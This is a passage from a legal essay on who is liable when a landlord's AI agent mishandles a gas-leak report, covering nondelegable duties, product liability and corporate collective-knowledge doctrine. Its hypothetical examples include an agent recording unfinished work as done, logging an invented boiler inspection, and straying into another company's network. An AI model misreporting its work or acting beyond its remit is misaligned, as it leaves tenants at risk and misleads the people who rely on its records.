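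Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake* predicts that American courts will treat a physician's duty to a patient as nondelegable when the physician uses AI. But it expects the courts to ask whether the physician evaluated the AI's recommendation critically and whether a similarly trained colleague would have made the same decision. Those questions concern the physician's own care, so ordinary negligence law already covers them. *Mobley*, a hiring case, went forward on the different theory that the vendor was the employers' legal agent. A plaintiff who claimed a nondelegable duty under the federal housing statute would have to overcome *Meyer v. Holley*.

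### Buying a tool or delegating a job

A landlord could argue that using an AI agent delegates nothing, just as buying a hammer delegates nothing to its manufacturer. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a splinter from a badly made tool injured a worker's eye. The House of Lords held that his employer was not liable, because it had bought the tool from a reputable supplier and could not have discovered the defect. The employer had a personal duty to take care over its workers' equipment, but the manufacturer was not performing that duty on its behalf. Parliament changed the rule for employees in 1969, but a landlord could still use the reasoning against a tenant.

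The tenant's best reply is that a tool helps a person do a job, whereas this AI agent did the job itself. If the building manager reads every report and uses the agent only to look up when the boiler was last serviced, the agent is equipment. If the agent closes reports that nobody else reads, the landlord has handed over part of its duty. The NHS example supports the tenant because the trust also bought a product rather than a contractor's services. Cases where an employee approves the agent's decisions without really checking them will be hard to classify.

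### Software cannot be negligent

The hardest premise to defend is that the performance fell below reasonable care. Negligence is a failure to act as a reasonable person would, and an AI agent is not a person. In *Clark v. Dziabas*, the owner of the car could avoid liability by showing that neither he nor his mechanics had been negligent. A landlord would similarly argue that its software was not negligent, because software cannot be negligent.

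The tenant could try to show that a person responsible for the software was careless. The law firm Freshfields observes that when a chatbot makes a false statement, the negligence may lie less in the output than in human decisions about design, testing and deployment. In the original example, the integrator had switched off a confirmation step, and the developer's testers had seen the model record unfinished work as done. If either company was careless in work that counts as performing the landlord's duty, the landlord is liable on conventional principles.

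That approach requires the least change to the law, but the tenant needs the companies' records to prove the claim. The developer's carelessness may also be too remote, because the developer trained a general model and may never have heard of the landlord. The approach fails completely in the no-fault variant. Mandagere reports the taskforce's view that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure difficult to predict.

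Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose a way to judge the AI agent's conduct directly. Many legal rules excuse people who did not know or intend something. For example, a newspaper that makes a false statement about a public figure is liable only if it knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. The best justification for such rules is that people who feared liability for honest mistakes would say and do less, but software has no liberty to protect and does not fear lawsuits. Ayres and Balkin would therefore either presume that an AI program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, or measure its conduct against an objective standard such as reasonable care. The people and companies that use the program would bear the liability. Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing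 a human with an AI agent.

The AI agent's handling of the gas report fell short of an objective standard, as the same handling by a caretaker would have, whether or not any human was at fault.

Conduct can be unreasonable even when everyone behind it was reasonable. The Learned Hand formula, which courts sometimes use to decide whether someone was negligent, shows how. It treats leaving out a precaution as negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose that the AI agent wrongly closes one gas report in 10,000, and that one wrongly closed report in ten leads to a $2 million poisoning. The expected loss per report is then $20. If having a person check each report costs $50, the landlord is not negligent under the formula for leaving out the check.

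The figures are very different for the one report that the agent wrongly closed. Ignoring that report carried a one-in-ten chance of a $2 million loss, an expected loss of $200,000, while an engineer's visit might have cost $200. No reasonable person handling the report would have skipped the visit. The landlord's system was reasonable, but the agent's handling of this report was not. Vicarious liability already covers similar cases, in which a careful employer's employee acts carelessly.

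In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care in using AI agents cannot eliminate the risk to other people. In the example, the remaining risk is $20 a report. The tenants bear it under ordinary negligence law, but the landlord bears it under an objective standard for the agent's conduct.

Ayres and Balkin do not always apply their idea this strictly. When they discuss false statements by language models, they compare the model to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist, and would hold its designers liable for negligence in design and training. That test concerns human decisions, so it would not help the tenant in the no-fault variant. Judging the agent's own conduct fits better with their view that replacing a human with an AI agent should not lower the duty of care, but a landlord's lawyer could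 also find support in the article.

Whether a court could accept the stricter version depends on whether the doctrine is a form of vicarious liability, which is disputed. If the duty is the hirer's own, as English and Australian judges hold, a court need only find that the tenant did not receive the care the landlord owed, not that the software was negligent. That is fairly easy to find when nobody looked at the boiler. If the doctrine is a form of vicarious liability, as the American Restatements classify it, there must ordinarily be another wrongdoer, and software cannot be one. The taskforce relied on the same distinction when it ruled out vicarious liability for an AI system's actions but accepted that a nondelegable duty could apply. An American judge would therefore have to depart further from existing law than an English judge to accept the stricter version.

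A judge would also have to choose the standard of care. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) raises the concern that courts might expect more of AI agents built for a particular field than of general-purpose ones, which could discourage OpenAI or Google from building specialised agents. For work that a person used to do, the obvious standard is the care a reasonable person would take in the same job. Under that standard, the landlord would not be liable for every injury. If the tenant had reported only a rattling noise, and the agent had booked an engineer for the next morning, a poisoning during the night would not show a lack of care.

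The human standard is less useful when no person could do the work. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a hospital tool that detects tumours from patterns too subtle for a doctor to see. If the tool missed such a tumour, a careful doctor would have missed it too, so the patient could not show a lack of care by that standard.

The last option is to treat the AI agent as the landlord's own tool. An article in *Colorado Lawyer* (2026) argues that a system built into an organisation's daily work is "simply how the organization chooses to act". On this view, an organisation that keeps authority over the system's adoption, configuration and use remains responsible for foreseeable harm. This fits the Restatement of Agency and stops the landlord from blaming the machine. But it leaves the tenant with an ordinary negligence claim, in which they must show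 that the landlord was careless in choosing, configuring or supervising the agent.

| How the court treats the AI agent's failure | Original example | No-fault variant |
|---|---|---|
| As the result of human carelessness at the integrator or developer | Landlord liable if the tenant proves that carelessness and ties it to the landlord's duty | Landlord not liable |
| As conduct below the standard of a careful person | Landlord liable | Landlord liable |
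| As the failure of the landlord's own tool | Landlord liable only if it was careless itself | Landlord not liable |

Only the objective standard helps the tenant when no human was careless. (Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would instead add a malfunction rule to negligence law.) The tool approach is more orthodox but has an awkward consequence: the landlord would have to pay if a caretaker ignored the gas report, but not if a carefully chosen AI agent did. Kolt sees a similar problem in agency law, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. If liability depends on how much control an operator exercises over its AI agent, the operator can reduce its liability by controlling the agent less.

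### People outside the duty

Even if a court accepts the objective standard, that standard helps only people to whom the deployer owes a nondelegable duty. The tenant is one of them, and an NHS patient would be another. So would an employee in England whose employer used an AI agent to run part of its system of work.

The company with the damaged computers is in a weaker position. It was never in the landlord's care, so its claim lacks the features listed in *Woodland*. Some American categories protect strangers, but only where there is a particular kind of danger or a statute. The equipment rule in *Maloney* applies to threats of death or serious injury, and an AI agent that strays into a company's network does not usually pose one.

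The peculiar risk rule is more promising. The company could argue that an AI agent able to run code on other people's systems is dangerous unless somebody confines it, and that deployers have had reason to know this since the Hugging Face attack. The argument would be fairly strong against a business that uses AI agents to probe networks for security flaws. It is weak against the landlord, whose agent was meant to sort repair reports, because breaking into computers is not a danger inherent in that work. The company would probably have to rely on ordinary negligence, and it would lose if nobody was careless.

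A nondelegable duty also does not widen the kinds of loss that the law compensates. It can change who pays for carelessness, but the rule in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* would still bar the company from recovering if it had lost only income.

Ramona Rath, an ordinary driver with faulty brakes, owed a nondelegable duty, so private users are not exempt as a class. But the Australian whose AI agent allegedly removed another customer from a fitness class was not doing anything comparably dangerous, and he had not taken responsibility for that customer. Someone who rents out a single flat may owe the tenant the same duty as a large property company would. The duty depends on the relationship or the activity, and using an AI agent does not by itself create such a duty. A judge could recognise a new category for AI agents, but would need a reason that applies beyond the case at hand.

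### Moving the duty up the supply chain

Parties other than the deployer could also hold the duty. Justice Traynor wrote the California Supreme Court's opinion in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), four years before *Maloney*. Chester Vandermark had bought a new Ford from an authorised dealer, Maywood Bell. About six weeks later, the car pulled to the right on a freeway and hit a light post, seriously injuring him and his sister. An expert testified that a piston in the braking system had not moved back far enough, which eventually caused the brakes to apply themselves.

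Ford argued that nobody had proved the car was defective when it left Ford's control. The car had passed through two other dealers before it reached Maywood Bell, which then removed the power steering unit. Ford also left the final inspections, corrections and adjustments to its dealers. Traynor held that Ford, as the manufacturer of the completed product, "cannot delegate its duty" to deliver cars free from dangerous defects, so it could not escape liability on the ground that a dealer might have caused the defect. The rule covered defects "whether negligently or nonnegligently caused", including defects in parts from suppliers.

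The dealer was also strictly liable. Traynor thought this fair because manufacturers and dealers could divide the cost between them over the course of their continuing business relationship. A later California ruling, summarised by the law firm Severson & Werson, applied *Vandermark* to Yamaha's American distributor. A dirt-bike rider said that an authorised dealer had installed the throttle badly, and the court held that the jury should have been told that the distributor was liable for the dealer's negligence in assembling the bike.

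The integrator is the closest equivalent to Ford because it sells the completed AI agent. If a court treats the agent as a product, the integrator cannot defend itself by tracing a defect to the developer's model. It also could not blame an authorised installer that set up the agent badly for the landlord.

The landlord is a customer, not a dealer, so if it switches off a confirmation step, it is more like a driver who tampers with the brakes. That comparison is harder to make when the integrator sells an AI agent that is unsafe until the customer finishes configuring it. The tenant could argue that the integrator has left the final safety checks to the landlord, as Ford left them to Maywood Bell. The integrator would answer that Ford authorised its dealers to do that work as part of its sales network, while the landlord only bought a product.

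*Vandermark* gives less support for holding the developer liable. The ruling places responsibility mainly on whoever makes the finished product, and a company that sells access to a general model supplies a component. A developer is in Ford's position when it sells its own finished AI agent, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Agent. English law may become less favourable to developers as AI agents improve. Pinsent Masons reports the taskforce's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes while operating autonomously. This prediction concerns liability in general rather than nondelegable duty.

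A more basic limit to the analogy is that Ford's duty concerned defects, whereas the landlord's concerns reasonable care. In the no-fault variant, *Vandermark* would prevent the integrator from blaming other companies, but the tenant would still have to show that the AI agent was defective. Traynor did make that somewhat easier. The trial judge had excluded the expert's evidence about possible causes of the brake failure because no direct evidence supported any of them. Traynor held that the plaintiffs could prove a defect by circumstantial evidence, particularly since the crash had made it impossible to tell how the part had been installed. A tenant could make the same argument about an AI agent that left no usable logs.

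### Paying for models that nobody can inspect

A small landlord cannot examine a language model, so making the landlord pay for the model's mistakes is uncomfortable. Htin argues that the burden of checking an opaque system can be so high that a deployer who does not check it is not negligent. But Rath was liable even though she could not have found the fault in her brakes. The landlord also does not need to understand the model to keep gas reports away from the AI agent, give tenants an emergency number that a person answers, or buy from an integrator that accepts liability for errors.

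The last option depends on bargaining power. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin say that a deployer liable under a nondelegable duty could claim a contribution from the developer under a 1978 English statute, but that its contracts may limit or exclude the claim. Integrators have the same difficulty with their own suppliers. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* describes a "squeezed middle" of businesses that take on liability towards customers and may be unable to pass it on to the model's developer. In the no-fault variant, the developer was not careless, so the landlord might have nobody to recover from unless it had negotiated an indemnity or could prove a defect. The risk of being left with the whole loss is the main drawback of the objective standard, and it is greatest for deployers too small to negotiate.

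Another objection is that developers will escape liability, because once the landlord has paid, the tenant has no reason to sue the company that could fix the model for everyone. Htin argues that developers can often add safety features for much less than it would cost all their customers to supervise the results, and that a developer is negligent if it shifts this cost to customers by selling a system they cannot reasonably oversee. A nondelegable duty does not stop the tenant or the landlord from suing the developer on that ground. But if one flaw causes modest losses for many small deployers, few of them will find it worth suing a large developer. The objection is a good reason not to rely on deployers' liability alone, but it does not justify leaving the tenant uncompensated in the meantime.

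Critics may also say that deployers will avoid useful systems if they have to pay for every careless act. This objection is less persuasive where the AI agent would replace an employee, because the employer already pays for the employee's carelessness. If an agent makes a tenth as many careless mistakes as the staff it replaces, and they are no more serious, the landlord's bill for accidents falls by nine tenths.

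Some precautions may also be useless. A worried deployer might add an employee to approve the AI agent's proposals, but people are poor at monitoring systems that usually work. Htin cites a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people during a simulated fire. Every participant followed it towards a blocked exit instead of using a clearly marked safe route, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier. A nominal human check might help the landlord look careful under ordinary negligence law, but under a nondelegable duty judged by the objective standard, it would help only if it stopped the agent from closing the gas report.

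## Collective knowledge: the rule, its leading cases and its critics

A nondelegable duty can make a landlord liable for someone else's careless work, but it doesn't establish what the landlord knew. That knowledge matters for fraud, many regulatory offences and most claims for punitive damages. If a caretaker learns at work that a boiler is leaking, the law treats his employer as knowing it too. It is harder to decide what a company knew when several employees each knew some of the facts but none knew enough alone.

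Courts that apply the collective knowledge doctrine add up what an organization's employees knew. Lawyers also use the name for two other ideas, and much of the argument about the doctrine comes from confusing the three.

### Three employees and a blocked flue

Suppose a landlord has three employees and no AI agent. The caretaker knows that a bird's nest has blocked the boiler's flue, the pipe that carries away exhaust gases, but he thinks the boiler is off for the summer. The receptionist knows the boiler is running, because a tenant asked her to have it switched on, but she does not know about the nest. The lettings manager knows neither fact and tells a new tenant that the heating is safe.

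| Claim | What it says about the landlord | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled facts | It knew that a boiler with a blocked flue was running | The caretaker's fact and the receptionist's fact, added together |
| Pooled intent | It meant to deceive the new tenant | The same two facts, plus the manager's false statement |
| Chosen ignorance | It avoided finding out about the danger | Further evidence, such as an order to the caretaker never to report defects in writing |

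Pooling employees' knowledge matters when the law imposes a duty on anyone who knows something, such as a duty to shut down a boiler known to be dangerous. If two employees each know one of the two facts that together show the danger, the only fiction is that somebody had put them together.

Pooling intent is a much larger step, because the manager honestly believed what she said. A court that found fraud here would be attributing to the landlord a dishonest purpose that none of its employees had.

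Courts have long treated people who deliberately avoid learning the truth as if they knew it, a rule usually called wilful blindness. The rule does not depend on combining what different employees know. A company can avoid the truth through its rules and reporting lines as well as through one person's decision. But the new tenant would need evidence of deliberate avoidance, and ordinary confusion between three employees would not be enough.

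### Thirty-one cash withdrawals

The usual authority for the doctrine is Judge Hugh Bownes's opinion for the First Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Federal law required banks to report, within 15 days, any customer's cash transaction of more than $10,000. A wilful failure to report was a felony if it was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

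James McDonough was a regular customer at the bank's Prudential branch. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, he handed a single teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in cash in one lump sum. The bank filed no reports on these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after a grand jury demanded its records. It argued that several cheques meant several transactions, each below the reporting threshold. Bownes disagreed because the regulations defined a transaction by the physical transfer of cash, and there had been one transfer each time.

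The bank also argued that it had not known it was breaking the law. The trial judge had told the jury that the bank knew whatever any one employee had learned in the course of the job. In the instruction that made the case famous, she added that if employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all". She was therefore telling the jury to pool the employees' knowledge of a legal duty, whereas most later disputes have concerned their knowledge of facts.

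The bank objected that a jury could use this instruction to convict it merely for having poor internal communications. Bownes replied that large companies divide their work and knowledge into small parts, so the instruction was "not only proper but necessary". He relied partly on earlier prosecutions of trucking companies. In one, a court had said that a company could not plead innocence on the ground that no single employee had held all the information.

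To convict, the prosecution had to prove that the bank knew about its duty and also that the bank meant to disobey the law. Many summaries leave out this second requirement, wilfulness. The judge told the jury it could find wilfulness if an individual employee had wilfully failed to file a report or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its obligations. To decide whether there was such indifference, the jury was to consider how the bank had taught its staff the law, checked their compliance and responded to warnings.

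There was evidence for both. A former teller testified that the head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report him because he was "a good customer". Staff suspected that he was a bookmaker and was arranging his withdrawals to avoid the reports. Instructions to add up a customer's transactions appeared in a memo to branch managers and head tellers, in the branch manual and on the back of the reporting form. An auditor had discussed the rule with Murphy and another head teller, Carol Orlandella.

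The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts and acquitted McDonough, Murphy and Orlandella. The trial court fined the bank $1.24 million, out of a maximum of $15.5 million ($500,000 for each felony). The First Circuit upheld the convictions.

Pooling employees' knowledge probably mattered little in this case. If the jury believed the former teller, one employee, Murphy, knew about both the withdrawals and the duty to report them. But the jury acquitted Murphy of helping the bank to break the law, so it may have convicted the bank for its indifference as an organisation. The verdict does not show which basis the jury used. Either way, *Bank of New England* supports pooling employees' knowledge of facts and holding a company responsible for ignorance it chose, but not pooling intent.

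### Courts pull back

The first major retreat from the rule came in a case about water-damaged carpets. Mohammad Ali Saba had paid Air France to fly 575 carpets from Austria to Washington. Air France's staff packed them badly, in breach of the airline's own rules, and its cargo handler at the airport left them outside for five days. Rain damaged 86 of them. An international treaty capped the airline's liability by weight unless it had committed "willful misconduct". The trial judge found that the mistakes, taken together, amounted to willful misconduct.

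The federal appeals court in Washington reversed him by two votes to one in *Saba v. Compagnie Nationale Air France* (1996). The packers did not know that anyone would leave the carpets in the rain, and nobody had proved that the handlers knew the packaging would fail. In a footnote, Judge Laurence Silberman wrote that separate acts of negligence cannot, on their own, combine into a wrongful corporate intent. He distinguished *Bank of New England* by saying that the bank's wilfulness had depended on the wrongful intent of specific employees. But the instruction Bownes had upheld also allowed the jury to find wilfulness in the bank's indifference as an organisation.

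In *Southland v. INSpire* (2004), the Fifth Circuit applied a similar rule to securities fraud. Shareholders said that INSpire, which sold software and services to insurers, had misled them about its products and finances. The court held that it should consider the state of mind of the officials who made, ordered or approved a statement, or who supplied information for it, rather than the collective knowledge of all the company's staff. A company therefore does not commit securities fraud merely because one officer says something false while an uninvolved colleague knows the truth.

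The Fifth Circuit did not reject pooling employees' knowledge in all areas of law. It quoted earlier decisions in which judges accepted that a company may have its employees' combined knowledge but refused to combine their intentions. In the blocked-flue example, a court following those decisions could hold that the landlord knew of the danger but had not defrauded the new tenant.

Tatel's opinion in *United States v. Science Applications International* (2010) went further and rejected pooled facts as proof of scienter under the False Claims Act, the federal law against fraudulent claims on the government. Science Applications, an engineering company, advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive material. It had promised to avoid conflicts of interest but was also working for companies with a stake in such recycling. The trial judge told the jury to combine the knowledge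 of all employees into "one collective pool of information". The jury found that the company had knowingly submitted 60 false claims for payment, which led to a judgment of about $6.5 million.

Judge David Tatel, writing for the same appeals court as in *Saba*, ordered a new trial. Under the Act, a person acts "knowingly" if they know that a claim is false, deliberately avoid the truth or recklessly disregard it. The instruction allowed the jury to find the company liable even if no individual knew about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts. The company could therefore have owed triple damages for fraud when its employees had only failed to share information.

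Tatel rejected pooling facts to prove knowledge, but he left plaintiffs a way to hold companies liable when they keep facts apart. If a contractor's structure prevented it from learning that its claims were false, the plaintiff may be able to prove deliberate ignorance or recklessness. A plaintiff who has only scattered facts must therefore explain why the company never put them together.

### When nobody can name the person who knew

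Shareholders have particular difficulty proving who knew what. Under a 1995 statute, their complaint must state facts supporting a "strong inference" of scienter, usually before they can obtain any of the company's internal documents. If they also had to name the guilty official, a company could escape liability by keeping its decisions private.

Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit dealt with this problem in *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Inc.* (2008). Tellabs, which made equipment for fibre-optic networks, told investors that demand for its main product was strong. According to the complaint, it was at the same time shipping customers tens of millions of dollars' worth of units they had not ordered. Its largest customer had just halved its orders.

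Posner first explained why a false statement does not by itself prove corporate fraud. A clerk might accidentally overstate earnings, and executives might carelessly repeat the figure in public, without anyone intending to deceive. But suppose General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs in 2006 when it had sold none. Posner reasoned that some official who approved such a dramatic announcement must have known it was false, even if the plaintiff could not say which one. He thought it similarly hard to believe that no senior manager at Tellabs knew the truth about its most important products, and let the case continue.

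In the SUV example, the judge infers that at least one person is guilty and excuses the plaintiff from naming them at the start. This is sometimes described as collective scienter, but it does not combine what different people knew.

The Second Circuit made this explicit in *Teamsters Local 445 Freight Division Pension Fund v. Dynex Capital Inc.* (2008). A pension fund claimed that Dynex and a subsidiary had misled investors about bonds backed by loans on manufactured homes. The trial judge found the case against the two named executives inadequate but let the claim against the companies proceed. The Second Circuit agreed that a complaint can be sufficient without naming a guilty individual. To win at trial, however, the plaintiff must prove that someone whose state of mind counts as the company's acted with scienter. The fund's complaint failed because it identified no report that would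 have shown anyone at Dynex that the statements were false, but the court allowed the fund to amend it.

Six years later, in *In re Omnicare, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2014), the Sixth Circuit tried to settle whose state of mind counts as the company's. It had previously attributed to a company the knowledge of an officer who had not made the statement at issue. As Orrick's *Circuits Split on When to Impute Employees' Knowledge to Corporation* explains, the judges now worried that this approach could make a company liable because a junior employee in another country knew something that contradicted its statement. They also thought that too narrow a rule would undermine the securities laws' aim of full disclosure.

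Their compromise covers three groups: the person who made the statement; anyone who beforehand ordered, prepared, reviewed or approved it, or supplied information for it; and any director or senior manager who later ratified, tolerated or recklessly disregarded it. The last group matters when a chief executive who knows the truth stays silent while an uninformed press office misleads the public. Under this rule, the blocked-flue landlord would not have committed securities fraud even if the caretaker had known everything, because the caretaker had nothing to do with the manager's statement.

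*Southland*, *Tellabs*, *Dynex* and *Omnicare* are all securities cases, and the last three mainly concern what a complaint must contain. They do not decide whether a regulator can pool facts to prove that a company knew of a safety problem.

Recent practice still follows the narrow rule. Goodwin's *Securities Snapshot* (August 2026), a law firm newsletter, reported a case in which the court's instruction required a single corporate official to have had the guilty state of mind. The plaintiff lost on every count. Goodwin called the instruction a "critical shield" for companies. It prevents plaintiffs from pooling employees' knowledge, but they can still use circumstantial evidence to show that some official must have known.

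In *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, Petrin (2026) writes that US courts have recognised collective scienter, which treats the combined states of mind of several people as the company's own, and he suggests building on it for harm caused by AI. One of his two authorities is *Gutter v. DuPont* (2000). But the Fifth Circuit quoted a passage from the same decision under which at least one person must have the knowledge needed for fraud, and a court cannot infer it from disconnected facts known to different people.

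His other authority, *Romo v. Ford* (2002), is more useful to an injured person. It concerned punitive damages for a fatal rollover accident. A California appeals court held that the family did not have to show which committee or officer had acted with malice, as long as the evidence supported an inference that people with authority had consciously disregarded safety. That reasoning is closer to Posner's SUV example than to pooled intent. The US Supreme Court later sent the case back for the judges to reconsider the size of the award.

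### England and Australia

English judges rejected pooled intent in *Armstrong v Strain* (1952). The owner of a bungalow knew that it had serious structural defects. His estate agent, who did not know this, gave the buyers a false assurance about the property without the owner's authority or knowledge. The buyers sued for fraud, arguing that the owner's knowledge and the agent's words together made a fraudulent statement, but they lost. Patrick Devlin, the trial judge, reasoned that two innocent states of mind cannot add up to a dishonest one, and the Court of Appeal agreed with the result.

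The owner was an individual, but the reasoning applies equally to a company and its staff. The decision matters less to buyers than it did in 1952, because a 1967 statute lets many people who were misled into a contract recover damages without proving fraud. In criminal law, English courts traditionally looked for a "directing mind", a person senior enough for their guilt to count as the company's. In 2023, Parliament extended this to a wider group of senior managers for many economic crimes, but prosecutors using that route must still find one manager who committed the offence.

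Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, prosecutors can also prove that a company authorised or permitted an offence by showing that its corporate culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. The Code's definition of culture includes policies, rules and practices, in the company as a whole or in the part where the offence took place. For offences of negligence, the Code expressly allows a court to aggregate the conduct of any number of employees, even if no individual was negligent, but it has no similar rule for aggregating intentions.

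A prosecutor in the landlord example could therefore rely on a practice of keeping defects out of written records, without proving who started it. Prosecutors have seldom used the culture provisions, partly because culture is hard to prove. Parliament has also excluded the provisions from some important areas of financial law.

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, has proposed a more precise test, which she calls systems intentionality. She argues that a company shows its state of mind through the systems, policies and practices it adopts. Because a system coordinates many people's work, a court can ask what it was designed to do and what it would ordinarily produce. If the landlord learned that the lettings staff were giving false assurances but still sent defect reports only to the caretaker, the court could treat this arrangement as evidence that the landlord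 was willing to let the false assurances continue. The same reasoning could extend to automated processes.

*Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024) shows how a court can examine a system in this way. Productivity Partners ran a college whose students paid with government loans. The college had been calling new students to check that they wanted to enrol, and withdrawing inactive students before they became liable for the fees. In 2015 it dropped both safeguards to increase its revenue, knowing this raised the risk of enrolling people who did not understand the commitment or could not do the course. Australia's High Court upheld a finding of unconscionable conduct, a civil wrong that covers seriously unfair business practices and does not require an intention to deceive.

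The decision fits Bant's theory but is not a difficult test of it. A senior executive, Blake Wills, knew what the college was doing, and the court also held him liable for his part in it. The court therefore did not have to decide whether a system can show a guilty state of mind when everyone running it is innocent.

### Do innocent fragments add up?

The best-known attack on the doctrine is *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997), by the lawyers Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein. They argued that the cases lawyers cite for collective knowledge, including *Bank of New England* and the trucking prosecutions, do not support convicting a company merely by adding up its employees' separate, innocent pieces of knowledge. On their reading, the companies had avoided learning things they should have learned, so the decisions are about wilful blindness.

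This is a good explanation of why the results seem fair. The Bank of New England had plenty of warnings, and one witness said its head teller had ignored the rule on purpose. The explanation is less convincing as an account of what the court decided, because the trial judge told the jury to add up fragments of knowledge and Bownes explicitly approved that instruction. Hagemann and Grinstein show that the instruction was probably unnecessary, but not that the doctrine is a myth.

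Their objection becomes stronger as a company grows. A firm with 1,000 employees has 499,500 pairs of people who might each hold half of an important fact. No reporting system could combine what every pair knows, so a strict pooling rule would sometimes charge a company with knowledge that it could not have gained through any reasonable effort. The instruction in *Science Applications* had this flaw because it pooled the knowledge of every employee and made no exception for a company that had looked carefully for conflicts.

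Defenders of the rule reply that, without it, companies would benefit from dividing information among employees. A landlord who works alone and knows that the flue is blocked and the boiler is running cannot plead ignorance, but a landlord with three employees can if none of them knows both facts, although it runs the same building and earns the same rent. Dissenting from Silberman's majority opinion in *Saba*, Judge Patricia Wald warned that customers would bear the losses from many employees' negligence in "compartmentalized functions". She feared "creeping unaccountability", whereas the majority feared that tort liability would gradually expand.

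Critics can answer that negligence law already deals with much of this. If carbon monoxide from the blocked flue poisons the new tenant, the landlord is vicariously liable for the caretaker's failure to report the nest. Pooling the facts would add little to the claim for compensation. It matters more for punitive damages, where the landlord's knowledge could increase the award, and for regulatory duties that depend on knowledge. The case for pooling is much stronger for these duties than for fraud. A bank that has to report large cash withdrawals has to organise itself to notice them. But fraud involves dishonesty, which is hard to attribute to a company if everyone involved was honest.

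Chosen ignorance covers companies that separate facts on purpose, but only if someone can prove the purpose. That can be hard, because a company that arranged for its executives not to hear bad news may look much like one that is badly run. This difficulty is the best argument for keeping some form of pooling. Australia's rule on failing to maintain a culture of compliance is a compromise, because a prosecutor can rely on what the company neglected to do without proving why. The rule would apply to the landlord if nobody had told the caretaker to report a blocked flue, but probably not to a landlord whose sound reporting system had failed once.

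## What a company knows when its AI agents and logs hold the facts

In the cases on collective knowledge, courts combine what different employees knew, so at least one employee knew each fact. An AI agent can receive a fact, act on it and store it without any employee seeing it. Suppose the log kept by the landlord's AI agent shows that the agent received a carbon monoxide report, closed it and never contacted an engineer. Nobody at the landlord opened the log before the gas poisoned the tenant. A claim for punitive damages could depend on whether the landlord knew what was in the log.

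### Notice without a reader

Existing law answers part of this question by distinguishing knowledge from notice. A company can have notice of a fact that none of its staff know, for example when a letter reaches the right office but nobody opens it. Every US state except New York has adopted a version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which an electronic message can count as received even if no individual is aware of it. The Act applies when both sides have agreed to deal electronically, as a landlord and tenant might if the lease tells tenants to report needed repairs through an online portal. The tenant's report would then have reached the landlord even if only software processed it.

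This helps when a duty starts with notice, such as a duty to repair a defect once a tenant has reported it. It helps less with the log, because the log is an internal record, not a message from someone. Receiving a message also does not show that the landlord understood the danger and disregarded it, as a claim for punitive damages roughly requires.

### The extended corporate mind

Diamantis, who proposed treating some algorithms as a company's employees, wrote about corporate states of mind in a 2020 article, *The Extended Corporate Mind*. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch*, he argues that the law must sometimes treat companies as if they "know" information stored on their servers and "intend" decisions their automated systems reach. Otherwise, he warns, companies will become increasingly immune from liability as they move work from employees to algorithms.

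His argument adapts a theory from the philosophy of mind. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes useful facts in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he opens the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. Their argument relied partly on Otto always having the notebook with him, being able to consult it easily and trusting what he reads in it.

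A maintenance database can meet similar conditions. If the building manager looks up service dates there every day and relies on them, it makes sense to say the landlord knows when the boiler was last serviced. Nobody consults the activity log, so it is more like a diary that someone else has kept about Otto and left in his attic.

The theory could also help the landlord, because an extended corporate mind could hold false beliefs, just as a person can. If the landlord's staff relied on the inspection register, with its invented inspection, the landlord could argue that it honestly believed the boiler was safe. The tenant would point to the log, which contradicted the register. A court would need a rule for choosing between the two records, and Clark and Chalmers's conditions favour the register because people used it.

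Diamantis's claim about intention is harder to accept than his claim about knowledge. A company can store a fact and use it later, much as a person does, but treating the invented inspection as something the landlord intended is open to the same objection as pooled intent.

### Measuring access to a fact

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes to measure how quickly and reliably a company could establish a fact. Each method of finding out receives a score between 0 and 1:

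score = 1 / (1 + *T*/*R*) × (1 − *E*)

*T* is the expected time the method takes, and *R* is a reference time chosen to suit the context. *E* is the total chance of error, which combines the chance that the search fails (*a*), that an AI system misstates what the search found (*b*), and that the final check goes wrong (*c*):

*E* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)

The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available method. The company counts as knowing the fact if that score reaches a threshold, which depends on the legal standard and the stakes.

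Suppose the landlord can use an AI search to find out whether its agent closed any gas report without arranging a visit. The search takes two minutes, and the three chances of error are 5%, 2% and 1%, so *E* is about 0.08. If *R* is 20 minutes, the score is about 0.84. A second landlord keeps paper files, which take an hour to check with a 1% chance of error, so its score is about 0.25. With a threshold of 0.7, only the first landlord knows about the closed report.

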